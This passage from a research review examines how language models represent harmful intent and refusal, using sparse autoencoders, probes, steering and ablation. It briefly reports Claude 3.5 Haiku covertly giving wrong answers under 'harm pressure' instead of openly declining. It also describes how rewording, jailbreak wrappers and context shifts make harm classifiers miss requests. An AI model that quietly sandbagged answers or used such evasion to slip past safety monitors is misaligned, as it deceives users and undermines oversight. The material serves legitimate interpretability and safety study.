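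Tiwari and colleagues found such a mismatch for truth in the same model and at the same layer. Ablating the 16 features whose vectors best matched the probe's direction changed 6.1% of the model's answers, while ablating 16 features chosen partly for how active they were changed 17.6%. A large weight in a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature, because the feature may rarely be active.

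The direction a probe finds also depends on how the researcher summarizes the prompt. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions in 12 small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples for each. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.982. But in the four chat models, taking the maximum over all tokens and taking the last token gave directions about 73° apart at the same layer. Removing the last-token direction changed detection based on the maximum by no more than 0.02. Because both directions detect harmful intent well, detection performance doesn't show which one the model uses.

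One result in the same paper seems to favor localization, though it partly follows from how the harm direction was defined. After removing that direction and fitting a new one to the same kind of summary, Llorente-Saguer found that average AUROC fell to 0.598 for the maximum and 0.780 for the last token. He reads this as evidence that the signal is concentrated along one direction within each method. But the direction he removed was the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation. Removing it gives the two groups the same average in the fitting data, which leaves a linear classifier little difference to use, whether the direction corresponded to one SAE feature or many.

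### Is harm unusual?

If small sets of features do badly at detecting almost anything, the DeepMind result is weak evidence about harm in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks, ranging from identifying front-page headlines to judging grammar, mostly using layer 20 of the base version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when data were scarce or unbalanced, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

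A single feature can appear to represent a concept while responding to something narrower. In one of the researchers' failed cases, a feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a feature for the English expression than for the concept. A feature that seems to represent harmful requests could be similarly narrow, and a probe built on it would then miss the same request in another form.

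So sparse probes are weak on other concepts too. This counts against using the DeepMind result as evidence that harm is more distributed than those concepts. It doesn't show that harm is localized, since many of those concepts may also be distributed.

Anthropic's results look more favorable to SAEs. In preliminary work from 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. Their SAEs were trained on extra biology text, and the classifiers could use all the features rather than a fixed small number. When they took each feature's maximum over the prompt, the features matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic data. Raw activations did better on prompts written by people. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts that were translated into other languages or encoded,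 where they scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90.

The conflict is smaller than it appears. The topic was narrower, the SAEs had more relevant training, and the classifiers could use as many features as they needed. Kantamneni and colleagues also argue that the baseline was too easy to beat, because taking the maximum of each raw activation coordinate over a prompt works poorly. On 60 of their own tasks, SAE probes that used maximum values beat a last-token linear probe 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to.

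The Anthropic team also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as one trained on the features. This could mean that information about harm lies outside the dictionary, as in DeepMind's third explanation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that their SAE instead underestimated the strength of its features, leaving a little of each one in the error. They did not test either idea.

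### The same request in a different context

All these experiments look for one set of features that works across many prompts. But the features that respond to a request can change when only the text around it changes. Mei and Ma (October 2026) measured this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 27 SAEs from eight language models. They altered each of 1,000 prompts without changing the underlying request. Some changes added irrelevant context or put the request inside a formatted wrapper, and others altered only punctuation or a few words.

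To separate systematic changes from noise, the researchers looked for features that changed by a large amount and in a consistent direction. When a prompt had five variants, at least four had to move the feature the same way. On variants not used in the selection, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool. Context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than small edits did in all 27 SAEs.

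The researchers next asked what this does to a safety classifier. They trained linear classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that people or models had labelled safe or unsafe, and froze them before changing the prompts. When a prompt changes, the classifier's score changes by

Δz = Σ wᵢΔfᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on a feature and Δfᵢ is the change in its activation. A feature with a weight of 2 that changes by 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 that changes by 1.2 contributes 0.6. The feature with the smaller weight matters more here. The same happened in the experiment, where the features that Mei and Ma selected for their recurring changes contributed about twice as much on average as those with the largest weights.

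The Gemma classifier gave nonzero weight to 415 features and the Llama classifier to 862. These numbers favor the view that harmful intent is spread over many features, though they depend on the SAE and on how strongly the training penalized extra weights. The changes were more concentrated, with about 20 features per prompt accounting for 43% of the total contribution to the change in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Features selected for a different kind of alteration accounted for less, 33% in Gemma and 44% in Llama, so which features mattered depended partly on what had changed.

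The alterations reversed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, even though AUROC stayed above 0.90. Resetting the selected features to their original values corrected about 72% of the resulting errors. However, Mei and Ma reset the values only inside the classifier. They did not change the language model's activations or look at its answers, so this is not an ablation of the model either. The experiment does show that a list of "harm features" drawn up from plain requests may be incomplete for the same requests in another context. Anyone planning to ablate the features on such a list would need to check it on several versions of each request.

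### Harm or wording?

A more basic objection is that probes may detect only the vocabulary, phrasing and format that distinguish harmful datasets from harmless ones, rather than harm itself. If a sparse probe needs many features but those features mostly track wording, this shows only that the datasets differ in many ways, not how the model represents harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this case in *False Sense of Security*, using probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but many were much less accurate on new datasets. The accuracy of a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, mostly scoring above 95%.

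The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, so a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as malicious. After the researchers paraphrased the same sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the original phrasing seems to have caused most of the errors. Individual words also mattered, since the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming terms, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

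Yet the models themselves classified harmful and harmless prompts with at least 96.5% accuracy when Wang, Wei and colleagues asked them directly. The models had the information, but the probes had learned something easier. Probes are therefore limited evidence of where harm is stored, because they may succeed by detecting wording and may fail even when the model represents harm.

Some of the collapse may also come from measuring accuracy, which depends on a fixed cut-off between harmful and harmless scores. The cut-off may be wrong for a new dataset even when the ranking is still good. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that a cut-off that caught 90% of harmful prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% in another, although the probes still ranked prompts in the second dataset better than chance. AUROC does not depend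 on a cut-off, which may be one reason Llorente-Saguer saw much better transfer. His directions came from AdvBench and Alpaca and had an average AUROC of at least 0.96 with harmful requests from other collections. He had also removed final punctuation from every prompt; otherwise, the presence of a full stop would have separated AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly.

A fairer test is to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the text, on prompts where alarming words appear in both groups. Tsatsos did this for four base models with XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a process with questions about killing a person. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text classifier scored 0.73. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but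 alarming prompts, but at most 3% of everyday instructions. They appear to detect more than words, but they respond partly to whether a request looks harmful.

The DeepMind experiment is less open to this objection than most. Its training data included harmless tasks containing alarming text, so a detector of alarming words would have failed, and the linear probe also worked on harmless tasks that were not in its training data. But the researchers added jailbreaks only to harmful prompts. A probe could therefore have learned to treat the elaborate role-play typical of jailbreaks as a sign of harm, which would still have helped with the two new jailbreaks in the test. Smith and colleagues themselves list jailbreak language among the concepts that might accompany harmful intent without being part of it. Testing the probe on harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers would show how much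 its success depends on that language.

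## The case that detecting harm is spread out and refusing is not

The best evidence for a single direction comes from studies of refusal, and the best evidence for many features comes from attempts to detect harm. Both findings could be right if they describe different stages of one computation, in which many features detect signs of harm in a request and feed into a few parts that control whether the model refuses. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the two stages are separate, that harm detection drives refusal, and that detection depends on more parts than refusal does.

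### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so on ordinary examples a direction for harm looks much like a direction for refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 by studying the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for harmful instructions that the model refused or to those for harmless instructions that it accepted.

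At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions were closer to the group that matched their harmfulness, but at the last token of the whole prompt, they were closer to the group that matched the model's response. The researchers also tried neighboring tokens, but the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception were closer to the group that matched their harmfulness in every model.

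Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still sort requests by harm at the later token but misclassify these ones, which would explain both the result there and the model's wrong responses. Steering the model and counting refusals does not show whether this is so, because pushing a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse.

They therefore added the question about whether a request could cause harm, which they call the reply-inversion test. It reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, since a harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, "Certainly", and a harmless one for a word of refusal, "No". A harm direction and a refusal direction should then push the answer in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

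| Request in the question | Intervention | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example. In the cake example, "No" was already the right answer, so the direction may have had no effect or may have promoted the word "No". In the bomb example, the direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. This is good evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm, but it does not show that the model still represented the bomb as harmful when it answered "No".

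#### Replications in other models

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed, so that exactly one of them refused. For each model, they computed a harm score from its activations and measured how well the score predicted that model's own refusals. They then combined the two results:

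Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Here π(A) is the probability that A's score is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that A answered. Suppose both scores measure the same property of the prompt and don't depend on what each model is about to do. If π(A) is 0.7, then π(B) must be 0.3, because B answered every prompt that A refused. Π is then 0. If each score instead tracks its own model's decision, both probabilities exceed 0.5 and Π is positive.

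The median was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, each model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. The harm signal at the earlier token is therefore largely independent of the refusal decision, as Zhao and colleagues claimed after testing far fewer models.

The separation also depends on the layer. Mishra and colleagues found that, in the first 40% of the network's layers, the last token of the prompt tracked the model's decision no more closely than the instruction token did. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. The paper reports similar structure in five model families.

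The reply-inversion test has had mixed results elsewhere. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used it with 11 categories of harm in three models. For each category, they computed a harm direction, subtracted the part along a general harm direction, and steered harmless requests with the remainder. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. Steering can thus affect harm judgments much more than refusals, or the reverse, even though categories that strongly affected one usually affected the other.

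Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering first seemed to reverse 23% of replies, but it reversed none when he repeated the test with steering of matched size and a random direction as a control. The causal evidence is therefore weaker for some models than the original paper suggests.

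#### Separate from refusal, but perhaps close to the wording

The harmfulness signal that is independent of refusal also seems to be more than a shallow one. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. It correctly identified 75% of persuasively phrased harmful requests to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

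Mishra and colleagues got a much less favorable result with a larger set of reworded requests. Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62, while a simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.75. Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model. Linear probes at the same token scored 0.81, but a classifier trained on the same examples, using a general-purpose summary of each sentence's meaning, scored 0.79. Activations had a clear advantage only on persuasively phrased requests, where the linear probe beat that classifier by 0.11 in AUROC but needed 2,000 examples of each class.

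Most of what a probe detects at the last instruction token could therefore come from the text itself, without any deeper assessment of harm, and may not be the signal that leads to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found one useful direction for harm and one for refusal, so the existence of separate directions doesn't show that harm is more spread out. The harm directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, which suggests that detecting harm is the more varied stage. But researchers have to intervene on the parts of each stage to compare how many it needs.

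### A multiple-choice test in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic came closest to making that comparison, in the November *Circuits Updates*. They studied what happens when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a factual question and says they will use the answer to cause harm. The model often gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. The researchers call this harm pressure. It is convenient to study because each question has two possible answers, one known to be correct, and the model only has to choose a letter.

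They wrote 129 such questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model had mostly stopped favoring the right answer rather than reliably choosing the wrong one.

#### Finding where the answer goes wrong

The harmful context usually did not change which answer the model represented as correct. A feature that normally responds to correct answers was less active overall under harm pressure, but it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases.

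Another possibility was that the model selected the correct answer as usual and a later layer reversed the choice. To test this, Goel and colleagues looked at the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. The score depends on features at the current token, called the query, and features at the earlier token, called the key. Ignoring the parts that the features miss, it is roughly

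score = Σ qᵢkⱼMᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of features

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the strengths of a query feature and a key feature, and Mᵢⱼ is how much the head raises or lowers the score when both are active. Under harm pressure, the scores for the two answers became similar, and the wrong answer often came out slightly ahead. The error therefore arose in the attention heads and not in a later reversal.

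The researchers then looked for pairs of features that could have caused it. The usual pair, a query feature for needing an answer and a key feature for correct answers, still raised the score. But a refusal feature on the query side and harm-detection features on the key side together lowered it. The effect of this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with the correct-answer feature, so it reduced attention to whatever the harm features marked, not to correct answers as such.

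The researchers named this refusal feature "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it responds when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers something else. Steering negatively on it restored accuracy to 93%. Changing only its effect on the query side of some middle-layer attention heads gave the same result, which is better evidence that the feature acts through attention.

#### Steering on harm detection

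If one harm-detection feature were as central as the refusal feature, steering negatively on it over the correct answer should also have restored accuracy. It did not do so consistently. Steering positively on the same feature over the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but this required changing more layers, and earlier ones, than steering on the refusal feature did.

Goel and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for this asymmetry. Harm detection may be more distributed than refusal, with many layers contributing before the signal reaches the "refuse and redirect" feature. Several harm features may have to be suppressed together to change which answer scores higher. Or their dictionary may be incomplete, since its reconstruction error interacts with the refusal feature in ways they have not worked out.

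An invented example shows how the first two readings could produce these results. Suppose a head gives the correct answer 2 points. It also subtracts 1 point from each answer for every unit of harm activity on that answer, but only while the refusal feature is active. The correct answer has five harm features at strength 1, and the wrong answer has one.

| Intervention | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Head favors |
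|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Wrong answer |
| Switch off the refusal feature | 2 | 0 | Correct answer |
| Remove one harm feature from the correct answer | 2 − 4 = −2 | −1 | Wrong answer |
| Add 3 units of harm to the wrong answer | −3 | 0 − 4 = −4 | Correct answer |

One refusal feature works as a switch here, while no single harm feature does. But simple addition does not explain why negatively steering one harm feature failed in Haiku, because steering can push a feature below zero. If one of the five harm features went to −4, it would cancel the other four and the model would give the correct answer. Perhaps steering that strongly would have disrupted the model, or other layers restored the harm signal.

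The two interventions are also not directly comparable. The researchers chose the refusal feature because it interacted unusually strongly with these heads, and they steered on it at the point where those interactions converge. Harm features act on the text of the answers, where several can be active at once. The refusal feature's stronger effect might reflect where the researchers intervened more than how many parts each process uses.

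Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and they leave the asymmetry for future study. The asymmetry also concerns wrong answers, not outright refusals. They found signs of a similar mechanism when users describe medical symptoms or ask for a fake invoice, so it may extend beyond multiple-choice questions. Before chat training, the base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so later training must have either created the mechanism or put an existing one to new use.

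### Tracing refusal back to harm features

The Haiku experiment suggests that harm features act through refusal features, at least in one narrow task. Other researchers have looked for the same connection in ordinary requests by working backwards from refusal.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for earlier features that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far the activation at layer 15 extended along the refusal direction, then computed the gradient g of that quantity with respect to activations at layer 5. For an SAE feature with output vector d, the product g·d estimates how much a small increase in the feature would strengthen the refusal signal at layer 15.

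The researchers applied this to three harmless requests that the model normally answers, about hugging someone, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting paid by a client. The top features were specific to each topic and included sexual content for the hug, infectious disease for the bacterium and scams for the payment. Adding one of these features made the model refuse, usually with an explanation that matched the feature. With the infectious-disease feature, it warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". The features with the most negative scores for the hugging request concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures, which suggests that signs of harmlessness also count.

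As with Gemma 7B's warning about yoga, the model may have supplied these explanations only after it began to refuse. The gradients and the refusals are stronger evidence because they show that topic-specific features can cause refusal in this model, but they don't show that the model relies on those features when it refuses a harmful request. Lee, Breck and Arditi also wrote the three prompts to be near the border of refusal and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

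#### Suppressing harm features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the connection on requests that models do refuse, using chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they selected SAE features that pointed in roughly the same direction as refusal and affected the first word of the reply. They put the features selected for every category in a refusal set (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and treated the rest as harm features.

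They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the formatting tokens that end the prompt. The suppression rate is

(A − A′) / A

where A is the activity of the refusal features before the intervention and A′ is their activity afterwards. A fall from 10 to 5.2, for instance, gives 0.48. As a control, they did the same to random sets 100 times as large.

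| | Gemma 2 2B, harm features | Gemma 2 2B, random features | Llama-3.1-8B, harm features | Llama-3.1-8B, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Fall in the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is probably the clearest evidence that harm features drive refusal features in ordinary requests. The effect is large and fairly specific, although in Llama the random features produced more than a third as much suppression as the harm features. About half of the refusal activity remained in both models, so refusal must also have other inputs. Multiplying by −3 is also a form of steering, and setting the harm features to zero might have had a smaller effect.

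The experiment is weaker evidence on whether harm is more spread out than refusal, because the finding that harm features are specific and refusal features are shared comes partly from how Yeo and colleagues sorted them. They classified a feature as refusal if it mattered in every category and as harm if it did not. If Gemma had a general harm feature that responded to drugs, fraud and violence alike, this method would have classified it as a refusal feature.

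They obtained more independent evidence from harmful requests reworded to look innocent. When Llama answered such a request, its refusal features were 40% less active than on a plain version, while its harm features were only 10% less active. Zhao and colleagues reported the same pattern for some jailbreaks, in which the model still detects harm but does not refuse. In Gemma, the activity of the harm features also fell by 49%, so the rewording seems to have hidden some of the harm from the model.

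#### From specific harms to harmful requests

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a fuller account of what may lie between the specific features and refusal. They used a dictionary of 30 million features in place of Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs to estimate how strongly each feature affects later ones. One of their examples is a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write one for either product alone but refuses to write one for both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. To recognize the harm, the model has to combine two pieces of information that are harmless on their own.

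The researchers took a general feature for harmful requests and traced its strongest inputs across many contexts. These inputs were often features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer hacking, and they responded to ordinary text as well as to conversations. General features like this one respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one to an assistant, and they activate refusal features in later layers.

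When Lindsey and colleagues tested a disguised request about a bomb, the model wrote the word "bomb" without strongly activating its features for harmful requests. Artificially activating a feature for making a bomb switched those features on and could make the model refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal only to about 6%. Detecting a dangerous topic was apparently not enough, since the model also needed the intermediate step of connecting that topic to the user's request.

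Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms from its original training text, and that later training connects them to general features for harmful requests. Their dictionaries trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Park and colleagues found a compatible pattern in smaller models. Adding the category-specific part of a harm direction at one layer usually increased activity along the general harm direction in later layers, even though the two were at right angles at the layer where it was added.

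This account differs from the simple two-stage view because the signal narrows from many specific harms to a more general representation of harmful requests but does not stay narrow. Across 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features formed loose groups with different meanings, so the researchers concluded that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. The signal in Haiku may therefore be narrowest at the recognition of a harmful request rather than at the refusal that follows.

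Their method has limits that could affect this picture. It gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Goel and colleagues found the effect of harm pressure in those patterns, so a map of refusal that leaves them out may miss some of refusal's main parts.

### How the view could fail

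The two-stage view would be in doubt if refusal needed as many parts as harm detection when researchers counted both the same way. So far, they mostly haven't made that comparison. They usually count directions when arguing that refusal is compact, but count features when arguing that harm detection is distributed. Harm also looks compact when measured in directions, because Zhao and colleagues could change a model's verdict with just one. Refusal in Haiku, meanwhile, involves dozens of features.

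Several parts of the model write the refusal direction, which also complicates the case that refusing is not spread out. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced the direction to particular attention and MLP blocks in four models. Between 28% and 48% of the blocks before a chosen layer accounted for most or all of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, that was 13 out of 27. They conclude that refusal is not diffusely encoded, which is fair if the alternative is that every block contributes equally. But 13 blocks are not a single location, and in two of the models the remaining blocks also carried some of the signal.

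Reblitz-Richardson found nearly the reverse of the two-stage view in OLMo-3-7B. Refusal depended on little more than one harm direction in the model's moral representations, but many attention heads produced the refusal itself. The ten most important heads accounted for 45% of the effect he measured, and it took 67 to reach 80%. Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B depended on a broader range of moral content. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the heads most aligned with a shared refusal direction were concentrated in late layers in Llama and Qwen but spread over a wide range of layers in Gemma.

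The clearest counterexample is Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, in which detecting harm was compact and refusing was spread over layers and time. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the model's harm direction was nearly the same in six languages at layer 11, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others. Refusal developed in late layers and as the model wrote its reply. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass had no effect on the output, because the change faded within about two layers. Adding it at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones.

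In Llama-3.1-8B, Orgad and colleagues could localize refusal but not harm detection. Their result and the Haiku asymmetry both suggest that detection is harder to remove than refusal. Llorente-Saguer found that probes could still detect harm in models whose refusal had been removed. But a process can be hard to remove because it has backup features, it shares parts with general language understanding, or researchers have not found the right part yet.

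A fairer comparison would use the same model, prompts and dictionary for both stages. Researchers could rank features by their effect on the model's judgment of harm, rank them separately by their effect on refusal, and ablate progressively more features from each list. If disrupting the judgment required ablating many more features than disrupting refusal, across several categories of harm, the two-stage view would have direct support. If both declined at a similar rate, the apparent difference would probably come from how earlier studies measured it.

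### Small and older models

Much of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Lee, Breck and Arditi used a model with two billion parameters, and the larger of Yeo and colleagues' two models has eight billion. Both groups used SAEs that other researchers had trained on base models instead of chat models. Such SAEs often work well on chat models, but they may lack features that a model gains when it learns to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, but a lightweight one from October 2024.

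The claim that harm and refusal are separate has been tested more widely than the claim that harm is more spread out. Mishra and colleagues confirmed the separation in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion. Nobody has repeated the Haiku steering comparison at that scale, so it is unclear whether a single refusal feature would have as much influence in a larger model.

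In models that reason before answering, a measurement at the end of the prompt comes before much of the relevant computation. When Reblitz-Richardson began the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with text that treated harmless requests as suspicious, the model refused all seven requests he tried. The decision to refuse was evidently not yet fixed when the prompt ended. Chua and colleagues found a related effect in ordinary chat models. For some disguised prompts, harm was barely visible in the activations until the model started writing a harmful answer. Detection and refusal may therefore alternate during a reply instead of happening once each in a fixed order. The evidence for this in reasoning models is thin, however. Kompella and Mahajan's finding that refusal builds up during generation rests on Sarvam-30B alone, because the second model in which they checked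 parts of their account was not a reasoning model.

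## Why removing one feature can show nothing

Goel and colleagues could not reliably restore Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by steering against one harm-detection feature. One explanation they offered was that they would have to suppress several such features together. Whenever researchers ablate one feature and the model behaves as before, either the model did not use the feature, or it did and the rest of the network could produce the same behavior without it. The second case can arise in at least five ways, so a null result from one ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

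### A threshold that the remaining features still pass

Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine and three SAE features activate. A general harm feature adds 4 to a harm score, a feature for illegal drugs adds 3, and a feature for dangerous chemicals adds 3. The model refuses if the score is 5 or more.

| Features removed | Harm score | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes |
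| General harm | 6 | Yes |
| Drugs | 7 | Yes |
| Chemicals | 7 | Yes |
| General harm and drugs | 3 | No |
| General harm and chemicals | 3 | No |
| Drugs and chemicals | 4 | No |

Leave-one-out importance is the change in behaviour when one feature is removed and the others stay. It is 0 for all three features, so a researcher who removed them one at a time and counted refusals would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they are the only reason the model refuses.

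*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates what philosophers call overdetermination with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock caused the bottle to break.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this result by considering every order in which the features could be added:

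φₖ = (1/m!) Σ [v(P ∪ {k}) − v(P)], summed over all m! orders of the m features

Here P is the set of features that come before feature k in a given order, and v is 1 if the model refuses with only those features active and 0 otherwise. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how much each attention head contributes to predicting whether a model's answer is right.

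If we add the features in the order general harm, drugs, chemicals, the score goes from 4 to 7 to 10, and the model starts to refuse when we add the drug feature. In every order, the second feature takes the score past 5. Each feature comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or 1/3. The general harm feature adds more to the score than the others do, but its Shapley value is the same because any two features are enough to cause a refusal and no single feature is.

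The gap between a value of 1/3 and a leave-one-out importance of 0 reveals redundancy. The value alone is not enough, because three features that each raised the probability of refusal by a third, with no overlap, would also have a value of 1/3. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing an AI model for a task, found such a gap for two of the system's inputs, a model's name and its description. Each was useful alone but added little once the other was present, and removing one at a time obscured this.

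However, calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. With 20 features there are already more than a million possible sets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of sets. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) did this for Inception-v3, an image classifier, and found that removing the 30 filters (small pattern detectors) with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy.

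### Feature splitting

The three features in the example stand for different ideas, but an SAE can also split a single idea among several features, as Templeton and colleagues saw with San Francisco. Suppose a larger SAE replaces the drug feature with two, one active on questions and the other on instructions. Each adds 3 to the score on its kind of request. Ablating the question feature has no effect on instructions, so if the test set contains equal numbers of both, the score falls by an average of 1.5 instead of 3.

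*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a real case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers looked for features that detect a word's first letter and found two for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on one feature, then on two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the split.

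*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes splits that are harder to spot than one between upper and lower case. In these, an SAE has several features for colour that also depend on something unrelated, such as gendered language or a word's grammatical role. In one redundant pair, the features fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. Searching for backups by checking which features fire together would miss that pair. In SAEs of a standard design, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features belonged to a redundant pair. An ablation that removes only one feature of a pair underestimates the concept's effect, whether the features are real units of the model or products of the SAE.

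### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because a feature can look like a general detector but fail to fire on some of the clearest examples. In another SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A narrower feature for "short" fires on that word instead. Its output vector points about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along that direction.

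The researchers tested this by ablating features while the model answered prompts asking for a word's first letter. On "short", ablating the narrow feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the narrow feature and ablated what remained, the effect was no longer significant. For that word, the narrow feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general feature.

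SAEs do this because their training penalizes active features. The word "short" always starts with S. An SAE can represent both facts with two features, or it can build the letter into the "short" feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off. The second option is just as accurate and activates one fewer feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known features. It appeared once one feature could fire only alongside another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted only cases where one narrow feature clearly dominated.

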